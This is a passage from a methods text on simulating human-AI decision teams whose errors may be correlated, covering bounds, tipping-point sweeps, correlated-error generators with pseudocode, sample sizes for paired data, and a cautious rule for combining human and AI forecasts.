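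Having the person answer before seeing the model's answer records what they thought without the advice, even if it doesn't change their final answer. A routing rule can use that first answer instead of the advised one. Someone building a simulation of review can compare the two answers to find how many of the model's errors the person would have corrected alone, how many of those corrections the advice overturned, and how many errors the person caught only after seeing the model's work.

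## Testing how far a conclusion depends on independence

An analyst without paired data can still find out whether a conclusion depends on independent errors. The analyst first calculates the best and worst results that the known accuracies allow. The next steps are to find the point at which the conclusion changes, simulate errors that overlap in different places, and collect data on the quantity that determines whether the conclusion holds. For example, in the hypothetical team from the section on routing, the model is right on 80% of items and the person on 75%. The model defers the 30% of items it is least sure of, and it is right on half of those.

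Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have long faced the same problem, because doctors often use two tests in sequence even though separate studies measured each one. These researchers also usually assume independence, partly because manufacturers don't usually report how their tests' errors relate to those of other tests, according to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, recommend varying the dependence over its full possible range to see how much the result changes.

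To test how far a conclusion depends on independence, the analyst first has to find where the simulation assumes it, which may be in a minor step. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* simulated replacing the first reader of each scan with an AI, using the second reader's recorded decisions. When the AI and the second reader disagreed on a scan that had never gone to arbitration, the study simulated an arbitrator with about the average accuracy of the real ones. This assumes that the new disagreements are no harder to settle than the ones the real arbitrators settled. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* notes that simulated arbitration cannot fully predict what people will decide when they see both a human and an AI opinion, so it had real readers arbitrate.

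### Bounds from the accuracies alone

For the routed team, the person's accuracy on deferred items is unknown. Out of 100 items, the person would be right on 75, and the model keeps 70 and defers 30. The person is right on at least 5 of the deferred items (16.7%), which happens if they would be right on all 70 that the model keeps. At most, they are right on all 30.

The model gets 65 of its 70 kept items right, so the team scores between 70% and 95%. Compared with the model alone, the result ranges from a 10-point loss to a 15-point gain. The two accuracies and the model's confidence scores are therefore not enough to determine whether delegation helps.

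Some conclusions hold even without assuming independence. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated COVID-19 testing in which people with a negative rapid test then take a PCR test. The rapid test detects 70% of infections and PCR detects 90%. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 97%, which is 27 percentage points more than the rapid test alone and 7 more than PCR alone. Without that assumption, the pair could detect anywhere from 90% to 100%. It therefore detects at least 20 points more than the rapid test alone, but might detect no more than PCR alone.

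An analyst can then add assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) does this for studies that judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. One assumption is a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the older test is wrong, the new one is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible if, for example, both tests use the same kind of swab and the swab missed the virus.

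For the routed team, the equivalent assumption is that the person is wrong on at least half of the model's errors. If this holds only on average over all items, the largest possible gain falls from 15 points to 10. If it holds among the deferred items, the largest possible gain is 7.5 points, the same as the estimate under independence, so that estimate is the best case rather than a central one.

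Bounds can also rule out independence. A study that treated PCR as perfect reported that a rapid COVID-19 test missed 15.4% of infections. Obradović instead assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, and estimated that the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%. If the two tests' errors were independent among infected people, the rapid test would miss the same share of infections whether or not PCR had found them, so the estimate would still be 15.4%, below that range.

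### The sweep and the tipping point

The next step is to vary the person's accuracy on deferred items across its range. The table keeps their overall accuracy at 75%, so lower accuracy on deferred items means higher accuracy on kept items. φ is calculated assuming errors are independent within each group, so the whole correlation comes from shared difficulty.

| Person right on deferred items | Person right on kept items | φ | Gain over the model (points) |
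|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 100% | 0.43 | −10.0 |
| 35% | 92.1% | 0.30 | −4.5 |
| 50% | 85.7% | 0.19 | 0 |
| 65% | 79.3% | 0.07 | +4.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | +7.5 |
| 100% | 64.3% | −0.19 | +15.0 |

The tipping point is 50%, the model's own accuracy on those items, and it corresponds to a φ of about 0.19. The analyst now only has to judge whether the person's accuracy would fall by 25 points on the deferred items.

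Earlier studies give conflicting guidance. Shi and colleagues' data give a φ of about 0.33 between one rater and Sonnet, which in this table would mean a loss of almost 6 points. In the routing studies, people's accuracy on deferred items was 9 points below their average in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking and 15 points below it in Xu and colleagues' mixed tasks. Falls of that size would leave this team a gain of about 5 or 3 points, respectively. The routing studies are the better guide because they measure people's accuracy on deferred items, which determines the result. But they used other tasks, on which the models deferred a smaller share of items.

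A conventional default value of dependence cannot replace the sweep. In one simulation, *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* represents moderate dependence by a covariance halfway between zero and its maximum. For this team, that would be a φ of 0.43, which is the worst case in the table under shared difficulty.

### Three ways to generate correlated errors

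The formula is enough for simple routing, but a workflow with retries, votes or time limits may need a simulation. The simulation should vary how much the human's and the AI's errors overlap while keeping each one's accuracy fixed. Otherwise, the results will mix the effect of overlap with the effect of accuracy.

One method gives each item a random difficulty, u, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each party then errs with probability N(b + σu), where N(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ sets how much difficulty matters. Raising σ alone would also change the average error rate. A formula in *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper about tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, shows how to prevent that:

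average error rate = N(b / √(1 + σ²)).

To keep the error rate at e, the analyst sets b to z(e) × √(1 + σ²), where z(e) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability e. For the example team, a σ of 0.61 for both the person and the model gives a φ of 0.15. The person then errs on 43% of items one standard deviation harder than average, and the model on 35%. On items one standard deviation easier than average, the person errs on 8% and the model on 6%.

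Another method uses a mixture in which both parties always fail on one set of items, their common blind spot. On all other items their errors are independent, with error rates lowered to keep each party's overall accuracy unchanged. For this team, a blind spot covering 4.2% of items gives the same φ of 0.15. The method suits causes of error that affect few items but make both parties fail on them, such as a fact missing from the case file that both read.

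The remaining method, a Gaussian copula with thresholds, draws two correlated normal scores for each item and counts a party as wrong when its score falls below a cut-off. The cut-offs set each party's accuracy, and the correlation between the scores controls how often both parties are wrong on the same item.

That correlation is the tetrachoric correlation, which differs from φ. *Generation of Multivariate Discrete Data with Generalized Poisson, Negative Binomial and Binomial* (2026) sets out a method for finding the right value, which Emrich and Piedmonte published in 1991. The analyst calculates the joint error rate that the desired φ implies, then solves for the correlation between scores that produces it. For the example team, a φ of 0.15 requires a score correlation of 0.27. An analyst who entered 0.15 as the score correlation would get a φ of 0.08.

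*A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) calls this shortcut the naive version. Some researchers use it knowingly. *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH* (2022), which simulated trials of treatments for a liver disease, used it partly because a simple correlation was easier to explain to clinical teams. This is reasonable if the report also gives the φ that the simulation actually produced.

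The pseudocode below applies the method separately to deferred and kept items, so the analyst can choose where the errors overlap.

```
for each group in (deferred, kept):
    e_H, e_M = error rates of person and model in this group
    phi      = error correlation wanted in this group
    joint    = e_H*e_M + phi*sqrt(e_H*(1-e_H)*e_M*(1-e_M))
    stop unless max(0, e_H+e_M-1) <= joint <= min(e_H, e_M)
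    find r so that standard normals x, y with correlation r satisfy
        P(x < z(e_H) and y < z(e_M)) = joint
    for each item in the group:
        draw x, y with correlation r
        person_wrong = (x < z(e_H))
        model_wrong  = (y < z(e_M))
        team_wrong   = person_wrong if deferred, else model_wrong
```

With only two parties, the analyst can skip the normal scores and give the person one error rate for items the model gets wrong and another for items it gets right, as suggested earlier for Shi and colleagues' data. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) proves that this produces the intended accuracies and φ. For a φ of 0.15 over all items, the two rates would be 38% and about 22%.

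Normal scores are more useful when a team has several members, but some sets of correlations are impossible for such a team. *A set of efficient methods to generate high-dimensional binary data* (2020) points out that a set of correlations can pass the usual checks, including the limits on each pair, and still match no possible pattern of errors.

The shared-difficulty method and the copula produce exactly the same four-cell table when there are two parties and difficulty is normally distributed. In the shared-difficulty method, however, the difficulty variable can also determine the model's confidence, and therefore which items it defers.

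### The same correlation in different places

Varying only φ can still give the wrong answer. The human's accuracy, the model's accuracy, and the set of deferred items are the same in every row of the next table, and φ is always about 0.15.

| Where the errors overlap | Person right on deferred items | Gain over the model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred items are harder for both | 55% | +1.5 |
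| A blind spot lies among the deferred items | 67% | +5.2 |
| The person shares the model's confident mistakes | 75% | +7.5 |
| A blind spot lies among the kept items | 78% | +8.5 |

In the third row, the person is right on 75% of deferred items and 75% of kept ones, but wrong on about 76% of the kept items that the model gets wrong. The gain is the same as under independence because the router never sends kept items to the person. In the last row, the gain is higher than under independence because more of the person's errors fall on kept items, where they don't affect the team's answers, so fewer fall on deferred ones.

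These cases don't cover everything a φ of 0.15 allows. With the accuracies and φ fixed, the result can still range from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so knowing φ exactly narrows the original 25-point range by only 5 points. The sweep has to vary where the errors overlap as well as how much they overlap.

Simulations of diagnostic tests show a similar effect. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests on 500 people, then estimated the tests' accuracies without using anyone's true infection status. Four were blood tests whose errors could overlap, and the fifth was a laboratory culture with independent errors.

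When the blood tests' errors overlapped among infected people, a statistical model that assumed independence produced 95% intervals that contained the culture's true specificity in only 8.3% of the simulated data sets. When the errors overlapped among uninfected people instead, the figure was 99.0%. A model that allowed for dependence only among uninfected people, when the errors actually overlapped among infected people, did no better than the model that assumed independence. Its intervals contained the true specificity in 8.4% of the data sets.

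The type of generator can matter too. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) generated dependent errors in three ways, with similar accuracies each time. In simulations based on tests for the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis, their method was unbiased for two of the generators but overestimated the tests' sensitivities by 3 to 7 points on average for the third, a shared-difficulty model. An analyst should therefore run at least two generators and check whether the conclusion holds under each.

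It also helps to choose the cases in advance. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends that analysts ideally specify the dependence beforehand, based on how the tests work. For a human-AI team, this could mean listing the likely causes of shared errors, such as blurred images or missing background, and checking whether each would lower the model's confidence. Causes that do so reduce the gain from routing, while the others mostly don't, although they do lower the oracle ceiling.

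### What paired data add

Fanshawe and colleagues compared results from a range of assumed error correlations with paired data, using a stool test for bowel cancer. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If a second test were equally good and its errors were independent of the first's, the pair would find 99.0%. Error correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would lower this to 96.8%, 94.5% and 92.2%.

Fanshawe and colleagues then examined the same patients' second tests. The second test missed the cancer the first had missed, so the two tests together found 90.0% of cancers, less than any value in the sweep. The measured correlation was 0.67, for which the sweep would have given 93.0%. The remaining difference arose because the second test found only 8 of the 10 cancers, while the sweep had assumed 90%. A sweep that varies only the correlation can therefore miss the true result if it assumes the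 wrong accuracy.

The study had 1,309 patients, but only the 10 with cancer provide information about missed cancers. The 95% interval for the pair runs from 59.6% to 98.2%. It narrowly excludes the estimate under independence and includes all the other values in the sweep.

For the routed team, the number of deferred items matters most. The earlier figure of about 380 answers comes from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within 5 points, with 95% confidence:

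n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.

If the model would defer 30% of items, a set of 1,280 contains 384 deferred items. The person's answers to those 384 are enough to test one routing rule. Having the person answer the full set takes more than three times as many answers, but it also shows how accurate the person is on the items the model keeps and lets the analyst try other thresholds.

Only 30% of items are deferred, so a 5-point margin of error on the person's accuracy becomes a 1.5-point margin on the gain. This narrows the range of possible gains from 25 points to 3. If the person scores 65% on the sample, the gain is between 3 and 6 points, and delegation clearly helps. If the person scores 55%, the gain is between about 0 and 3 points, which is barely above the tipping point. Distinguishing an accuracy of 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 deferred items.

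These margins assume that the model's 50% accuracy on deferred items is known, perhaps from a much larger benchmark. If it is estimated from the same 384 items, it is uncertain too. If the person's accuracy is 55% and the two parties' errors are independent among those items, the margin on the difference between their accuracies is about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 765 items. If the person and the model tended to err on the same deferred items, this comparison would be more precise because they would disagree less often.

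### A rule that works for every plausible AI

Sometimes the outcomes needed for paired data are too expensive or too slow to collect. Byun and Wilder consider a scientist who can cheaply ask a language model to forecast the results of many experiments, but must run an experiment to check each forecast. The scientist knows how closely the model's forecasts match their own, but not how closely they match the actual results. As described earlier, Byun and Wilder look for a rule that does no worse than ignoring the AI at any plausible level of AI quality.

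The rule starts from the person's own forecast and adds a small multiple of the AI's forecast. The person chooses the multiple by assuming the worst AI in the range. Negatively correlated errors help because when the person's forecast is too high, the AI's tends to be too low, so adding it helps correct the error.

Positive correlation between the person's errors and the AI's makes it harder to judge the AI's accuracy from their agreement. They may agree because both are tracking the truth or because both are making the same error, and the person can observe the total agreement but not how much comes from each source. For a given level of agreement, lower AI accuracy means that more of the agreement must be shared error, so the lowest plausible accuracy comes with the highest plausible error covariance.

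The section on accuracy gave the exact condition for a guaranteed gain, which limits that covariance. The algebra in the proof shows that it is equivalent to a simpler condition: once the person's forecast is calibrated, the AI's forecast, even at its lowest plausible quality, must have a higher covariance with the outcome than with the person's forecast. The person can measure the covariance with their own forecast before seeing any outcomes, but has to assume the covariance with the outcome.

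When the condition holds, the guaranteed reduction in squared error is

(δ × v − γ)² / (variance of the AI's forecast),

where δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the outcome, v is the share of the variance in the person's forecast that is noise, and γ is the highest plausible error covariance. Because the top line is squared, the guarantee shrinks quickly. If γ is half the largest value the condition allows, three-quarters of the guarantee is gone.

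The guarantee also shrinks as v decreases. Byun and Wilder see this as a move from complementarity towards automation, because when errors are positively correlated, the person can safely rely on the AI only where their own judgement is weak.

The same condition is sufficient for some yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund a project. In those cases, the rule overrides the person's decision only when even a pessimistic estimate of the AI's information justifies it. For numerical forecasts, the result for negatively related errors also holds without normal distributions if the AI's forecast always tends to rise with the true value.

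Byun and Wilder then simulated the rule. In the main sweep, the true values, the person's errors and the AI's errors all had the same spread, and only the error correlation changed. Their formulas and settings imply that the rule reduces squared error by 42% when the correlation is −0.5, 19% at zero, 5% at 0.5 and less than 1% at 0.8. At 0.8, a person who knew all the relationships could have reduced the error by about 5%, so the rule's caution lost most of the possible reduction. With the correlation fixed at 0.8, the rule helped only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the AI's.

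The simulated rule used 500 cases with known outcomes to estimate how much the AI could add, then halved the estimate to be safe. The scientist in the paper's example has no such cases, so the simulations show how a cautious rule performs with some paired data, not what a person can achieve without any.

Their real data come from two sets of forecasts. In the first, experts forecast 181 questions about future events from the ForecastBench benchmark, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of GPT-5. In the second, people predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and their errors had a correlation of 0.22 with those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. The cautious rule produced no gain on ForecastBench and reduced squared error by about 3% on the survey experiments.

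The correlation of 0.96 probably exaggerates how much the experts and GPT-5 share mistakes, because the errors in both sets of probability forecasts are measured against the same yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities that vary independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, on questions where half the answers are yes. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though their judgements are unrelated. The experts' average squared error of 0.514 is also odd, since answering 50% every time would give 0.25. The survey experiments are therefore better evidence of moderate positive correlation.

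Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the correlation by changing the model's instructions, for example by asking it to predict people's errors or to reason differently from them. Only one of 12 attempts made the correlation negative. That attempt, on the survey experiments, told the model to depart from what typical forecasters would say, and the correlation fell to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose by 23%, but the combined forecast improved, and its error was 6% lower than the person's alone.

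Relationships measured on one topic did not always hold on another. Byun and Wilder learned weights for the two forecasts from all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, squared error was about six times as high as with weights learned on that topic. For transgender rights there was almost no difference, and for ForecastBench questions about prices the weights from other topics did better. Each topic had few experiments or questions, so these figures are rough, but the variation between topics is a good reason to collect paired data on the task the team will do.

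### What a report should state

Okkaoglu and colleagues organise their simulation study under a standard set of headings known as ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities to estimate), methods and performance measures. The same headings suit a simulated human-AI team. A reader who wants to judge the result needs to know:

- which workflow the simulation represents, and whether the gain is over the person, the model or the better of the two
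- where each accuracy came from, and whether the person and the model answered the same items
- whether the person had seen the model's answer
- each step that assumes independence, and whether it means independence overall, given the true answer or given the item
- how the simulation generated errors, with the four-cell table for deferred and kept items separately
- the bounds, the tipping point and any evidence about which side of it the team is on
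- how much of the uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the simulation's random draws.

The last item matters because a long simulation can look more precise than it is. A run of a million items would estimate the example team's simulated gain to within 0.1 points for any chosen accuracy on deferred items, but it would provide no evidence about the true accuracy.
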